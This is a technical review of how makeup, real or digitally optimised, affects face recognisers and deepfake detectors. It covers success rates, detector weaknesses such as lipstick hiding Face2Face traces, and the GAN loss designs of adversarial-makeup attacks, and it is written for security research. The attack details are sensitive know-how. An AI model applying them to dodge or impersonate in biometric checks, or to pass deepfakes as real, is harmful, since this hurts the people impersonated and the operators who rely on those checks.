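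In 2020, Rathgeb and colleagues measured how often the attacks in MIFS succeed, as part of testing a detector for makeup attacks. They used a commercial recogniser to compare each after-makeup image with both photographs of its target, making 428 attempts in all. At a false-accept rate of 1%, 17.1% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 6.3% at 0.1% and none at 0.001%. The last threshold is unreliable because it depends on the one or two highest scores among 144,032 pairs of different people.

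The average attack scored 0.168, compared with 0.057 for strangers and 0.945 for two photographs of the same person. A typical imitation therefore closed only about an eighth of the gap between a stranger's score and a true match, though human viewers might have found it convincing.

### Makeup that adds years: AIM

Images from the web leave the camera, lighting and any later editing unknown. The AIM dataset has fewer of these unknowns. Idiap's *AIM (Age Induced Makeup) Dataset* (2019) page describes 456 videos of about ten seconds each, all recorded with one model of camera. In 240 of them, 72 people appear without makeup. In the other 216, 20 of the same people wear makeup that makes them look old. Professional artists used regular cosmetics, without prosthetics, to colour eyebrows and paint wrinkles on cheeks and foreheads at several levels of intensity.

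Kotwal, Mostaani and Marcel (2020) found in *Detection of Age-Induced Makeup Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* that old-age makeup lowered the median match score of a neural-network recogniser by 14%. Whether a drop of that size prevents a match depends on the original score and the system's threshold. If two photographs of a man scored 0.70 without makeup, a 14% drop would leave 0.60, still twice a threshold of 0.30. If poor lighting had already reduced the score to 0.33, the same drop would leave 0.28 and the recogniser would miss the match. Old-age makeup is therefore more likely to defeat a system when the threshold is strict or the image already scores poorly.

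Twenty people in makeup is a small sample, but it has an advantage over the web collections because the recordings include mild makeup as well as the most dramatic results.

### The work of skilled artists

Drozdowski, Grobarek and colleagues (2021), in *Makeup Presentation Attack Potential Revisited*, suspected that earlier datasets understated the threat from makeup because the makeup artists were not skilled enough. They searched the internet by hand for artists who seemed highly skilled and who posted their transformations into other people. From each source they took one image of the artist without makeup, one of the artist with makeup and one of the target. They accepted only high-definition video, chose sharp frames and avoided strong expressions and turned heads.

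The researchers tested impersonation by comparing the artist in makeup with the target, and concealment, their word for dodging, by comparing the artist with and without makeup. They also collected 366 images of everyday makeup on 33 faces as a control.

They used ArcFace and a commercial recogniser, and set the thresholds with about five million pairs of images of different people from another dataset. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded at each false-accept rate and, for everyday makeup, the share of true matches that the recogniser missed.

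| Recogniser and makeup | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, everyday makeup | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| ArcFace, dodging | 41.0% | 67.5% | 88.0% | 96.4% |
| ArcFace, impersonation | 90.2% | 68.6% | 37.3% | 9.8% |
| Commercial, everyday makeup | 0.0% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 7.5% |
| Commercial, dodging | 70.9% | 76.7% | 89.5% | 97.7% |
| Commercial, impersonation | 88.9% | 68.5% | 53.7% | 20.4% |

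The 0.1% column matters most in practice because the European border agency Frontex recommends that rate for several uses. At that setting, everyday makeup caused about one miss in a hundred or fewer. Skilled makeup succeeded more than two thirds of the time for every goal the researchers tested.

With the commercial recogniser, tightening the false-accept rate from 0.1% to 0.001% cut successful impersonation from 68.5% to 20.4% but raised successful dodging from 76.7% to 97.7%. Impersonation is the main threat at a border gate that compares travellers with their passports, so the gate's operator might accept that trade-off. An operator searching for people on a watchlist would not, because those people want to avoid a match.

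In one example, the commercial recogniser scored an artist in makeup as 16% similar to his own bare face and 69% similar to the target's. However, both recognisers identified one person despite full-face makeup, a seemingly different upper lip, and a new hair colour and style.

The samples are small. At the 0.1% setting, the impersonation rates correspond to 35 of 51 attempts on ArcFace and 37 of 54 on the commercial recogniser. A 95% confidence interval for the commercial result would run from about 55% to 79% if the 54 attempts were independent, but they were not, because all 54 were based on only seven bare-faced images. The result may depend on the work of about seven artists, and a different seven could give a noticeably different rate.

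### Whether the artist's skill decides the outcome

Drozdowski and colleagues conclude that an artist's skill matters much more than the artist's initial appearance. Their main evidence is that, without makeup, the artists resembled their targets no more than strangers do. Some artists also successfully impersonated targets of the other sex or a very different age. This is good evidence that an impersonator does not need to resemble the target beforehand.

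The study is weaker evidence about skill, which it did not measure. Nobody rated the artists, and the collection contains only skilled work, so it cannot show how much worse beginners would have done. The study also did not have several artists make up the same model to look like the same target, which would have shown how much the result changes with the artist alone.

The comparison with MIFS partly fills this gap. At a false-accept rate of 0.1%, 6.3% of impersonation attempts in MIFS succeeded, compared with 68.5% of the skilled artists' attempts, each time on a commercial recogniser. Better makeup probably accounts for some of that difference, but the photographs differed too. The newer collection, by Drozdowski and colleagues, has sharp, frontal images, while MIFS varies in pose, lighting and quality. Its target images also came from the artists' own posts, so each may be the very picture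 the artist copied, down to the pose, expression and lighting. For MIFS, the researchers had to find pictures of the celebrities themselves. A border gate would be more like MIFS in this respect, because the impostor might never have seen the stored photograph.

Choosing images online also favours striking results. An artist who tries ten celebrities may post only the three that worked, and a researcher looking for skilled work will notice the most convincing of those. The success rate then reflects the best published attempts rather than what the artist would typically achieve. Rathgeb, Dantcheva and Busch also consider retouching highly probable in photographs from social media, where an app can slim a face or enlarge the eyes in seconds, so some of the measured change could be digital. *Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework*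 describes a more recent collection that also draws on web images and the public Instagram pages of professional makeup artists, so the same doubts apply.

At least one attack has succeeded outside these showcases. Drozdowski and colleagues mention a woman who impersonated a man with makeup at a spoofing competition in 2013. This shows that the attack is possible, but one case is not enough to estimate how often it would work.

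Other results suggest that the attacker's and target's faces still affect whether impersonation succeeds. Drozdowski and colleagues cite their group's earlier work on Disguised Faces in the Wild, another set of web images. In that work, up to 20% of impersonation attempts succeeded at a false-accept rate of 0.1%, and success was more likely when attacker and target were similar in sex, age or facial proportions such as forehead height. Chen and colleagues also concluded that success depends on both faces as well as on the makeup. This makes sense physically, because makeup can make a nose look narrower but cannot move the eyes closer together. A very good artist may be able to compensate for many such differences, which would reconcile the two sets of findings, but nobody has tested this using the same faces and artists of different ability.

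### Current recognisers

A brief search found no success rates from 2025 or 2026 for unoptimised makeup on real faces against current recognisers, though such figures may exist. *The Effect of Disguise and Makeup in Facial Recognition* (Enfes and Toygar, 2025) still describes both as lowering accuracy. *AIFR* tests three widely used recognisers, ArcFace, AdaFace and MagFace, on portraits with makeup, but a diffusion model generated the images. An image generator can alter the face itself as it adds makeup, so its portraits are a poor substitute for photographs of people wearing cosmetics.

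*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) gives indirect evidence about everyday makeup. In a controlled photography session, a group of recognisers averaged 99.5% accuracy on bare faces, and the larger models stayed above 90% even when people wore face patterns optimised to defeat them. Models that tolerate those patterns would probably tolerate most everyday makeup. The results are weaker evidence about skilled impersonation, in which the artist tries to reproduce a particular person's features. Guetta and colleagues also ran a live test, a 2021 corridor experiment, but it included random makeup only as a control for an optimised design.

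The 2021 results for skilled artists are therefore still the most useful available. ArcFace remains a standard research model, so its results still apply wherever people use the same version. The commercial recogniser has probably changed since then, so its 2021 success rates may be too high or too low for the current product.

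## Makeup drawn at facial landmarks against deepfake detectors

Makeup can mislead most deepfake detectors only by hiding or imitating the traces of manipulation in an image. Five researchers at Monash University Malaysia published two studies in which software painted simple makeup onto real and fake faces. *Metamorphic Testing-based Adversarial Attack to Fool Deepfake Detectors* (Lim, Kuan and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the makeup worsened two detectors' performance. *Fairness Evaluation in Deepfake Detection Models using Metamorphic Testing* (Pu, Kuan and colleagues, 2022) varied the amount and position of the makeup and compared the results for men and women.

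### How the software draws the makeup

The program uses the open-source library dlib to locate 68 facial landmarks, then interpolates between them to outline the area for each cosmetic. It fills the outlines with colour to make eyeliner, eyeshadow, blush and lipstick. Lim and colleagues blurred all but the eyeliner so that the colours would blend into the skin.

The program applies makeup without using any information from the detector, so a face gets the same makeup whichever detector will classify it. This is a very weak form of black-box attack, so any large effect is more worrying.

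Pu and colleagues used several versions of the makeup. For "adaptive" makeup, the program adjusted the cosmetics to the average colour of a patch of skin between the eyebrows. For light, medium and heavy makeup, they sorted the faces into three groups by skin tone and fixed the intensities for each group.

Both studies left out images on which the program could not draw makeup, such as faces turned away from the camera. Neither reports asking people whether the results looked like real makeup.

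### Testing without a known answer

The researchers borrowed their method, metamorphic testing, from software engineering. Testers use it when they have no known correct answer to compare with a program's output. They run the program on two related inputs and check that the outputs are related in the expected way. For example, someone who does not know the sine of 1.2 can still check that a program returns the same value for 1.2 and for π − 1.2. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation.

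The relation in the Monash studies is that adding makeup should not change a detector's classification. Pu and colleagues argue that makeup alters the colours of a face without transferring anyone else's features to it, so it does not turn a genuine photograph into a deepfake. This is reasonable, but makeup added by software is still a digital edit, so a detector built to find any retouching would be right to flag it.

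A strict test of the relation would count every image whose verdict changed. The Monash researchers knew which images were fake, so they could compare accuracy before and after makeup instead. Accuracy is easier to interpret, but it can hide changes in opposite directions. If makeup leads a detector to pass ten more fakes and flag ten fewer real images, accuracy stays the same even though at least 20 verdicts have changed.

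### What happened to the two detectors

Lim and colleagues took their images from FaceForensics++, a collection of 1,000 real videos and several sets of fakes made from them. They used detectors trained on one type of fake, Face2Face, which transfers one person's facial expressions to another.

One detector, MesoInception-4, is a small neural network from 2018 whose developers had published a trained version. The other, TwoStreamNet, examines an image's fine noise as well as its colours. Its developers had not released the trained model or all of its settings, so the Monash researchers trained their own copy and chose the missing settings by experiment.

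The main test used 2,639 real images and as many Face2Face fakes, with and without makeup. Lim and colleagues report everything in the table except precision, which follows from their recall and specificity because the two groups are equal in size.

| Detector | Makeup | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MesoInception-4 | None | 86.00% | 74.31% | 97.69% | 97.0% |
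| MesoInception-4 | Drawn | 52.67% | 5.42% | 99.92% | 98.6% |
| TwoStreamNet, small training set | None | 99.62% | 99.51% | 99.73% | 99.7% |
| TwoStreamNet, small training set | Drawn | 55.48% | 11.03% | 99.92% | 99.3% |
| TwoStreamNet, large training set | None | 98.52% | 97.50% | 99.55% | 99.5% |
| TwoStreamNet, large training set | Drawn | 74.18% | 48.35% | 100% | 100% |

With makeup added, MesoInception-4 classified almost every image as real, so its accuracy near 50% did not come from random guessing. It detected about 1,961 of the fakes without makeup and only 143 with it. It also stopped flagging most of the real images it had previously misclassified as fake. These corrections slightly helped its accuracy but still violated the metamorphic relation.

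Recall is also the right figure to compare with the results of most attacks on detectors. *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors* (2020), for instance, used calculated noise to cut detectors' accuracy from over 95% to under 27%, but measured that accuracy only on fakes, which makes it equivalent to recall.

TwoStreamNet caught 48% of the fakes with makeup after training on about 367,000 images of each class, compared with 11% after training on 4,050. The larger set also drew on all 1,000 videos instead of about 440, so the improvement could come from having more people in the training data as well as more images. Without makeup, the version trained on the larger set caught 97.5% of the same fakes.

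The researchers also tested three types of fake that the detectors had not seen in training: Deepfakes, FaceSwap and NeuralTextures. Even without makeup, MesoInception-4 detected only 0.8% to 6.8% of them, and the TwoStreamNet copy trained on the small set detected only 1.6% to 12.2%. With makeup, neither detected more than 0.34% of any type. Accuracy fell by at most six points, only because the detectors already missed most of these fakes.

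The failure on unseen fakes also raises doubts about the TwoStreamNet copy. According to Lim and colleagues, TwoStreamNet's developers reported over 99% accuracy on all four types of fake, but the Monash copy scored about 50% on two of them. The results therefore show how makeup affected that copy, and the original might have performed better or worse.

### Makeup and precision

In this test, the large drop in accuracy came almost entirely from missed fakes. Makeup raised MesoInception-4's precision, the share of flagged images that are really fake, from 97.0% to 98.6%. The detector flagged 1,961 fakes and about 61 real images without makeup, and 143 fakes and two real images with it. Makeup lowered TwoStreamNet's precision by less than half a percentage point when the detector was trained on the small set, and raised it to 100% when it was trained on the large one.

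This result depends on the researchers putting makeup on the real images too. An attacker would add it only to the fakes, so MesoInception-4 would still flag the 61 real images alongside 143 fakes. Its precision would be 70%, purely because it caught fewer fakes.

Precision is almost meaningless on the unseen types of fake. TwoStreamNet's precision on FaceSwap fell from 86% to 33% after makeup, but the 33% is based on only three flagged images in the whole test, one of them a fake. With the larger training set, it flagged no images with makeup in two of the tests, so its precision there is undefined.

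Pu and colleagues report precision directly. They trained their own copy of MesoInception-4 on Face2Face images and tested it on 1,930 others, with equal numbers of men and women. The last column of the table is accuracy on women minus accuracy on men, in percentage points.

| Makeup | Recall, men | Recall, women | Precision, men | Precision, women | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 92.2% | 83.7% | 88.6% | 3.7 |
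| Adaptive | 28.3% | 44.2% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 7.7 |
| Light | 6.5% | 24.3% | 94.1% | 98.0% | 8.3 |
| Medium | 7.8% | 28.1% | 96.3% | 98.6% | 9.5 |
| Heavy | 21.5% | 50.7% | 92.1% | 95.6% | 13.8 |
| Light, eyes or cheeks (test 5) | 86.2% | 90.7% | 82.2% | 87.9% | 5.3 |
| Light, eyes or cheeks (test 6) | 85.2% | 89.8% | 80.8% | 87.8% | 6.2 |
| Light, lips only | 10.2% | 33.4% | 94.2% | 97.6% | 7.1 |

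Precision rose in every test where makeup did serious damage. It fell only in the two tests with makeup on the eyes or cheeks alone, by at most three points, and recall hardly changed in those tests.

Pu and colleagues give the standard formula for precision, true positives divided by all predicted positives, but their explanation in words is wrong. They describe precision as a share of the images predicted negative, and later explain its rise in terms that would fit recall, which fell. The precision figures can be checked independently, because accuracy and recall determine precision if there are equal numbers of real and fake images. On that assumption, all but one of the figures in the table agree with the formula to within four points.

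The exception is lipstick on women, where the reported accuracy of 61.86% and recall of 33.36% imply a precision of about 78%, but the paper gives 97.57%. If the precision and recall are correct, accuracy should be about 66%. If the accuracy and precision are correct, recall should be about 24%. Either way, the detector missed at least two thirds of the fakes.

### How much makeup, and where

Light makeup reduced detection the most. The detector caught 6.5% of fakes of men under light makeup and 21.5% under heavy makeup. For women, the figures were 24.3% and 50.7%.

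Pu and colleagues suggest that heavy makeup may be more obvious for the model to "comprehend and learn", but the model did not learn anything during these tests, and its training images had no drawn makeup. More likely, makeup hides traces of the original manipulation, but a lot of bright paint with visible borders may also look like manipulation to the detector. The false alarm rates fit this explanation. Calculated from recall and precision, they were about 17.5% for real men without makeup, 0.4% with light makeup and 1.8% with heavy makeup. The increase from light to heavy is small and rests on a handful of images, but the figures for women also rise.

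The makeup's position mattered even more than its intensity. Light lipstick alone cut recall for men to 10.2%, almost as low as full light makeup did, while light makeup on only the eyes or cheeks barely affected it. One table lists test 5 as the eyes and another lists it as the cheeks, but the eye and cheek results are so similar that the mix-up barely affects this comparison.

The lips may matter because Face2Face alters expressions, so many of its traces should be around the mouth. Lipstick would cover the detector's best evidence. If so, the most effective place for makeup should depend on how the attacker made the fake. A face swap might leave its clearest traces along the outline of the face, where none of these cosmetics are applied. The Monash results cannot settle this, because Pu and colleagues tested only Face2Face fakes, and the detectors in the other study missed most face swaps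 even without makeup.

### The gap between men and women

The detector was more accurate on women than on men in every test. This gap, which Pu and colleagues call the "bias factor", was 3.7 points without makeup, and heavy makeup widened it to 13.8.

Accuracy understates the gap between women and men in how often the detector caught fakes. With makeup, the detector correctly classified nearly all real images of both sexes, so almost all of the difference in accuracy came from the fakes, which make up only half of the test. Under heavy makeup, it caught 50.7% of the fakes of women but only 21.5% of the fakes of men, a gap of 29 points. Without makeup, the gap was two points.

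The researchers suspected an imbalance in the data, but balancing the images by gender reduced the gap in accuracy only from 4.09 to 4.00 points. Even in the balanced data, women were probably more likely than men to be wearing makeup, so the detector could have learned to recognise some fakes of women despite it but would have had little training on men in lipstick. Nobody has tested this explanation. One test would be to train the detector on equal numbers of men and women with and without makeup.

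Other detectors may favour men. Pu and colleagues cite Trinh and Liu's finding that detectors were more likely to mistake real women than real men for fakes. In *GBDF*, Nadimpalli and Rattani (2022) added gender labels to existing deepfake collections to compare detectors on men and women, and built a gender-balanced dataset to reduce the differences. The Monash result suggests that balancing the data by gender may not be enough, at least for MesoInception-4.

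A larger test would also need more people, because the Monash test images are video frames, and a detector is likely to classify frames of the same man similarly. The 29-point gap in recall is too large to dismiss as noise in individual images, but it could still depend on which people were in the test.

### Colour, blur and real cosmetics

The studies show that the drawing program defeats these detectors, but not whether the colour, the blurring or both are responsible. Blurring alone can remove the fine detail that a detector relies on. This is a particular concern with TwoStreamNet, because half of its design examines high-frequency noise. Neither Monash study reports testing colour and blurring separately on the same areas.

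Another group, Saeed, Ul Haq and Malik (2025), applied common ways of improving a face's appearance to fakes in *Realism to Deception* and measured the share that detectors passed as real. In one test, they blurred FaceForensics++ fakes by different amounts. The detector Xception missed 36% of the fakes after the weakest blur and 49% after the strongest, so blur alone added at least 13 points to the share of missed fakes. This effect is much smaller than in the Monash studies, where makeup added 69 points for MesoInception-4 and 88 for TwoStreamNet after training on the small set. The detectors also differed, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

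The tests on parts of the face also suggest that blur isn't the whole explanation. The program smoothed the blush and eyeshadow as well as the lipstick, but only the lipstick hurt the detectors' performance much. Either its colour mattered, or smoothing the mouth has a far larger effect than smoothing the cheeks. A blur-only control would distinguish between these explanations.

Lim and colleagues also tested whether real cosmetics have the same effect. They selected 505 fakes, from all four types, in which the person was already wearing makeup. TwoStreamNet detected 241 of them (47.7%) and MesoInception-4 detected 161 (31.9%). The researchers took these low rates as confirmation that natural makeup also leads detectors to classify fakes as real.

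The test does not support that conclusion, because it has no matched group of fakes without makeup. Even before the researchers drew any makeup, both detectors missed most fakes of three of the four types. Averaged over the four types, which had equal numbers of images, MesoInception-4 caught 21.6% of fakes, and TwoStreamNet caught 28.9% after training on the small set. Both detectors caught a larger share of the 505 naturally made-up faces, but the paper does not report how many of those came from each type. If they came equally from all four, the detectors did better on people wearing makeup, but if nearly all were Face2Face fakes, the detectors did much worse.

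Real makeup may also work differently because it is applied before filming. The deepfake software then processes the made-up face and leaves its traces on top of the makeup. The Monash program paints over the finished fake, where it can cover those traces. A deepfake of someone wearing makeup may therefore be no harder to detect than any other, even if painting lipstick onto the finished image works very well.

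### Beauty filters

Many people edit their faces in pictures before posting them, without intending to deceive a detector. Concas, La Cava and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Beauty*, studied skin smoothing, one of the most common edits. They trained two widely used neural networks, AlexNet and VGG19, to recognise deepfakes and, separately, morphs. They then smoothed the test images by increasing amounts, with a filter radius of 3% to 5% of the face's height, and used the same decision threshold as for the original images.

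| Task and detector | Missed fakes: original | 3% | 5% | False alarms: original | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes, AlexNet | 22.3% | 14.3% | 8.0% | 22.4% | 30.4% | 57.0% |
| Deepfakes, VGG19 | 30.1% | 42.7% | 48.4% | 30.2% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Morphs, AlexNet | 30.0% | 12.4% | 6.9% | 25.2% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Morphs, VGG19 | 20.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.1% | 90.0% | 100.0% |

The same filter had opposite effects on the two deepfake detectors. It made VGG19 miss more fakes, as makeup did with the Monash detectors, but it made AlexNet classify more real faces as fake. An attacker who smoothed a deepfake without knowing which detector would check it could make it easier to detect. Both detectors performed poorly even on unedited images, which limits how far the results apply to better detectors.

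Smoothing made both detectors flag more morphs. AlexNet's missed morphs fell from 30.0% to 6.9%, and VGG19 missed none. Concas and colleagues nevertheless write that the filters can make morphed images bypass the detectors. They show one morph that AlexNet accepted as genuine after smoothing, but their error rates show that smoothing usually made morphs easier to catch. When they smoothed the morphs but not the genuine photographs, VGG19 separated the two groups perfectly at the strongest settings.

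The problem in the morph test was false alarms. VGG19 flagged every genuine photograph smoothed with a radius of 3.5% or more. A border agency using such a detector would risk wrongly flagging travellers who had retouched their passport photographs. The exact rates may not be reliable, since every false-alarm rate for smoothed photographs is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that the test included few genuine faces.

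In *A Case Study on How Beautification Filters Can Fool Deepfake Detectors*, Libourel, Husseini and colleagues applied one of four Instagram filters to each of 232 real and 232 fake videos of celebrities. Depending on the filter, the changes could include makeup and alterations to the skin, eyes, nose and lips.

The filters lowered the area under the curve (AUC) from 91% to 76% for the detector CADDM, from 81% to 66% for RECCE and from 80% to 64% for FTCN. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real video, so guessing gives 50%.

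The filters also shifted these detectors' scores in different directions. On a scale from 0 (real) to 1 (fake), average scores rose by 0.1 for CADDM and 0.3 for FTCN but fell by 0.07 for RECCE. At a fixed threshold, the filters would therefore make a fake harder to detect with RECCE but easier to detect with the other two. Libourel and colleagues suggest that RECCE differs because it was trained only on real faces and so never learned to treat small artefacts as signs of manipulation.

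Some of the loss may come from compression rather than beautification. The researchers applied the filters by uploading the videos to Instagram, which normally compresses uploads, and compression is known to weaken deepfake detectors. The experiment needs a control for much the same reason as the Monash studies do, but the researchers do not describe uploading the same videos without a filter.

Libourel and colleagues also asked 21 people to judge 112 of the videos. Filters reduced their accuracy only from 69% to 66%, but raised their recall from 70% to 76%. Since half of the videos were real, these figures imply that people called 44% of filtered real videos fake, compared with 32% of unfiltered ones. Many participants mentioned skin texture as a reason for their decision. They apparently noticed the editing and took it as a sign of a deepfake.

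### Small edits and heavy ones

Changing the strength of an edit can also reverse its effect. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026), published in November, tested four kinds of retouching on a detector based on the neural network ResNet50. Its discussion matches its results table only if "positive" means a real image, the reverse of the usual convention. The error rates below assume that meaning.

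| Retouching | Missed fakes: slight | Missed fakes: heavy | False alarms: slight | False alarms: heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 21.7% | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Skin smoothing | 33.3% | 20.5% | 27.6% | 39.3% |
| Face brightening | 30.9% | 35.0% | 27.8% | 28.6% |
| Face lifting | 25.6% | 26.9% | 27.3% | 31.6% |
| Eye enlarging | 20.5% | 19.5% | 31.4% | 33.6% |

Slight smoothing hid fakes, while heavy smoothing made real faces look fake. Similarly, light makeup hid more fakes than heavy makeup in the Monash study. Together, these results make it more plausible that a strong edit itself looks like manipulation to a detector, although the two studies used different edits and detectors. Brightening is an exception, because more of it hid more fakes.

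Retouching here increased missed fakes by at most 13 points, far less than the damage drawn makeup did to the Monash detectors. Painting over the lips may be a stronger attack than ordinary retouching, or MesoInception-4 and the TwoStreamNet copy may have been unusually fragile.

### Rebuilding the face, and drawing moles on it

Saeed and colleagues obtained much higher miss rates with heavier processing. They tested six detectors on three deepfake collections. Besides Gaussian blur, they used FabSoften, which smooths blemishes and then restores some natural skin texture, and GFPGAN, a neural network that repairs poor-quality faces by generating new detail. Across all detectors and collections, 36% to 53% of fakes passed as real after blur, 56% to 70% after FabSoften, and 71% to 87% after FabSoften followed by GFPGAN.

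These rates include fakes that the detectors would have missed without any editing, so the enhancement did less harm than the rates suggest. Xception's AUC on fakes processed with both methods, the strongest treatment, avoids this problem. It was 21% before any retraining. If the real images were unprocessed, as the set-up suggests, Xception rated the real face as more likely to be fake than the enhanced deepfake in about four out of five pairs. Changing the threshold would not correct this ranking.

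The likely reason is that GFPGAN rebuilds much of the face. It replaces the traces that the detector was trained to detect with its own, which were not in the detector's training data. Makeup covers only parts of the face, so it should usually leave more of the original traces in place. But Saeed and colleagues show examples in which GFPGAN drastically altered a face, and they describe changes to apparent age, skin texture and symmetry. Such changes are a drawback for an attacker, because a deepfake that no longer resembles its intended victim is of little use even if it passes the detector.

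Drawn-on moles change the face much less. Saeed and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ain and colleagues in which attackers without access to the detectors' parameters significantly reduced the detectors' accuracy by adding artificial moles. Saeed and colleagues do not give the size of the drop. A mole adds a small dark detail and leaves most of the face untouched, so it cannot work by smoothing away traces across the skin. If the effect is large, some detectors must be sensitive to small additions as well as to lost detail, and a blur-only control would not fully explain why drawn makeup deceives them.

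## Digital makeup optimised against a face recogniser

The Monash program drew the same makeup regardless of which detector would analyse the image, but attacks on face recognisers often use a recogniser's output to design the makeup. The software edits a photograph, calculates how the edit changes the face's embedding, and adjusts the makeup until the face matches someone else or no longer matches the person in the photograph.

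### The combined objective

Most of these methods use a generator G, a neural network that takes a photograph x and a reference photograph y of somebody wearing makeup. Its output, x′ = G(x, y), should show the person in x wearing the makeup from y. Training adjusts the generator to reduce a weighted sum of losses. The details vary, but the sum usually looks something like this:

L = λ_adv · L_adv + λ_real · L_real + λ_make · L_make + λ_keep · L_keep

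The attack loss, L_adv, moves the embedding. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting Facial Privacy*, calculate it from K surrogate recognisers, as do Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffAM*. In its basic form it is

L_adv = (1/K) Σ_k [ 1 − cos( f_k(x′), f_k(t) ) ]

Here f_k(x′) is the embedding that surrogate k computes from the edited photograph, and t is a photograph of the target person. The loss falls as the edited face becomes more similar to the target. This version is for impersonation, the aim of nearly all the methods below. For dodging, the attacker would instead reduce the similarity between x′ and the original photograph x.

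The realism loss, L_real, comes from a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. If the discriminator gives x′ a probability D(x′) of being real, the loss is −log D(x′), which falls as the images become more convincing. The two networks train against each other and together form a generative adversarial network (GAN).

The makeup loss, L_make, keeps the cosmetics close to the reference. Histogram matching first recolours the lips, eye area and skin of x so that each has the same distribution of colours as the matching area of y. It gives the darkest lip pixels in x the darkest lip colours in y, and so on up to the lightest, without moving any features. The loss is the difference between x′ and this recoloured photograph.

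The preservation loss, L_keep, limits changes to everything else, such as the hair, the background and the shape of the face. It may compare x′ with x pixel by pixel, or compare the features an image-recognition network extracts from each.

The weights λ control the balance. A larger λ_adv gives a stronger attack but usually a less natural image. FGSM and PGD use a perturbation budget to cap the change to each pixel, but this loss has no such cap. Hu and colleagues accept extensive, visible changes as long as they look like makeup.

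### Training against several surrogates

As with noise, makeup optimised against several surrogates should transfer better than makeup optimised against one. Averaging the loss favours edits that move all the embeddings towards the target, and these edits are more likely to change features that other recognisers also use.

Hu and colleagues also resize the generated images and add noise to them at random during training. These operations weaken fragile patterns, so training favours changes that survive resizing and noise.

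An attack that minimises the average loss over several surrogates can make good progress while learning little that works on all of them. Suppose the similarities to the target are 0.50, 0.40 and 0 on three surrogates, which gives a loss of 0.70. Raising the first to 0.80 cuts the loss to 0.60, even though 0.50 was probably already enough for a match on that model and the similarity on the third is still 0.

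Most of the papers test on four face recognition models: IR152, IRSE50, MobileFace and FaceNet. Each model in turn is the unseen target, with the other three as surrogates, at a false-accept rate of 1%. Many papers also submit images to commercial services. Hu and colleagues obtained average confidence scores of 65 out of 100 from the Chinese service Face++ and 54 from Aliyun. These scores suggest that the attack transfers to some extent, but they are not success rates, which would depend on the threshold.

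### Eye makeup: Zhu and colleagues, and Adv-Makeup

Zhu, Lu and Chiang made the first attempt in 2019, in *Generating Adversarial Examples by Makeup Attacks on Face Recognition*. Their method transferred eye makeup to a photograph of a bare face and hid adversarial noise in the makeup. The resulting image deceived a recogniser whose parameters were available to the attacker. This white-box requirement is the method's main weakness, since someone who posts a photograph online rarely knows which recogniser will process it.

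*Adv-Makeup* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) targets recognisers the attacker cannot inspect. The software takes a bare-faced photograph and a photograph of someone wearing makeup, finds the facial landmarks in each, and cuts out the area around the eyes. A generator adds eye shadow to the bare-faced patch, and a discriminator compares the result with real eye makeup. Pasting the patch back into the photograph would leave a visible border, so further losses match its edges, colour and texture to the surrounding skin.

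Adv-Makeup's main innovation was meta-learning, a way of training for success on models that the attacker has not yet used. In each round, the software divides the three surrogates into two training models and one test model. It then

1. calculates a trial update to the generator for each training model;
2. measures how well each trial version attacks the test model;
3. updates the generator using the results from both steps.

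An update that helps against only one model gains little in the second step, which should discourage overfitting. Meta-learning raised average success on the unseen recogniser slightly, but the choice of photographs made far more difference. On photographs from a makeup dataset, average success rose from 43.0% with ordinary training on several surrogates to 44.8% with meta-learning. On LFW, a collection of mostly low-quality web photographs, it rose from 11.4% to 13.2%.

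Results also varied between research groups. Hu and colleagues tested Adv-Makeup on faces from the same makeup dataset and measured an average success rate of 15.8%. On FaceNet, the rate was 1.0%, compared with the 33.2% that Yin and colleagues reported. The groups used different target people and different numbers of source photographs, which may explain part of the gap.

Adv-Makeup's other weakness is that it changes only a small area of the face, which limits how far it can move the embedding. Hu and colleagues also found sharp borders around the eyes in its images. However, the small area makes the design easier to transfer to skin, which Yin and colleagues tried with temporary tattoos.

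### Copying a full face of makeup: AMT-GAN

Hu and colleagues extended the attack to the whole face with AMT-GAN. The user supplies a photograph of themselves and a reference photograph with the desired makeup, and the generator returns the user's face with that makeup. Once trained, the generator needs only one pass per photograph. But it is trained for a specific target person, so changing the target requires training it again.

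The difficulty was that makeup transfer and the attack interfered with each other. Few people have photographs of themselves in exactly the same pose with and without a given style, so researchers train makeup generators with a cycle. The generator adds makeup to a face, then uses the original bare face as a reference to take it off again. The result should equal the original:

L_cycle = ‖ G( G(x, y), x ) − x ‖₁

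In AMT-GAN, the image entering the second pass also contains changes designed to mislead neural networks. The generator is itself a neural network, so those changes can spoil its attempt to restore the face. Hu and colleagues therefore added another network, H, which removes the adversarial changes but keeps the visible makeup. During training, each generated image passes through H before it returns to the generator:

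L_cycle = ‖ H( G( H(G(x, y)), x ) ) − x ‖₁

The full loss includes a matching term for the reverse direction. H slightly improved image quality as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones. The FID fell from 37.5 to 34.4. An ordinary makeup-transfer network with no attack scored 27.7, so the attack still seems to have reduced image quality somewhat.

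Changing the reference photograph had little effect on AMT-GAN's success rate. This suggests that the attack depends less on the visible makeup style than on finer changes that the generator makes for every style. If so, someone who copied the colours by hand might reproduce the look without fooling the face recogniser.

AMT-GAN's attacks worked better on women's faces, and its images of women also looked better. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the gender imbalance in the makeup photographs used for training. They also report that facial features in the generated images were sometimes slightly out of place.

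### Describing the makeup in words: CLIP2Protect

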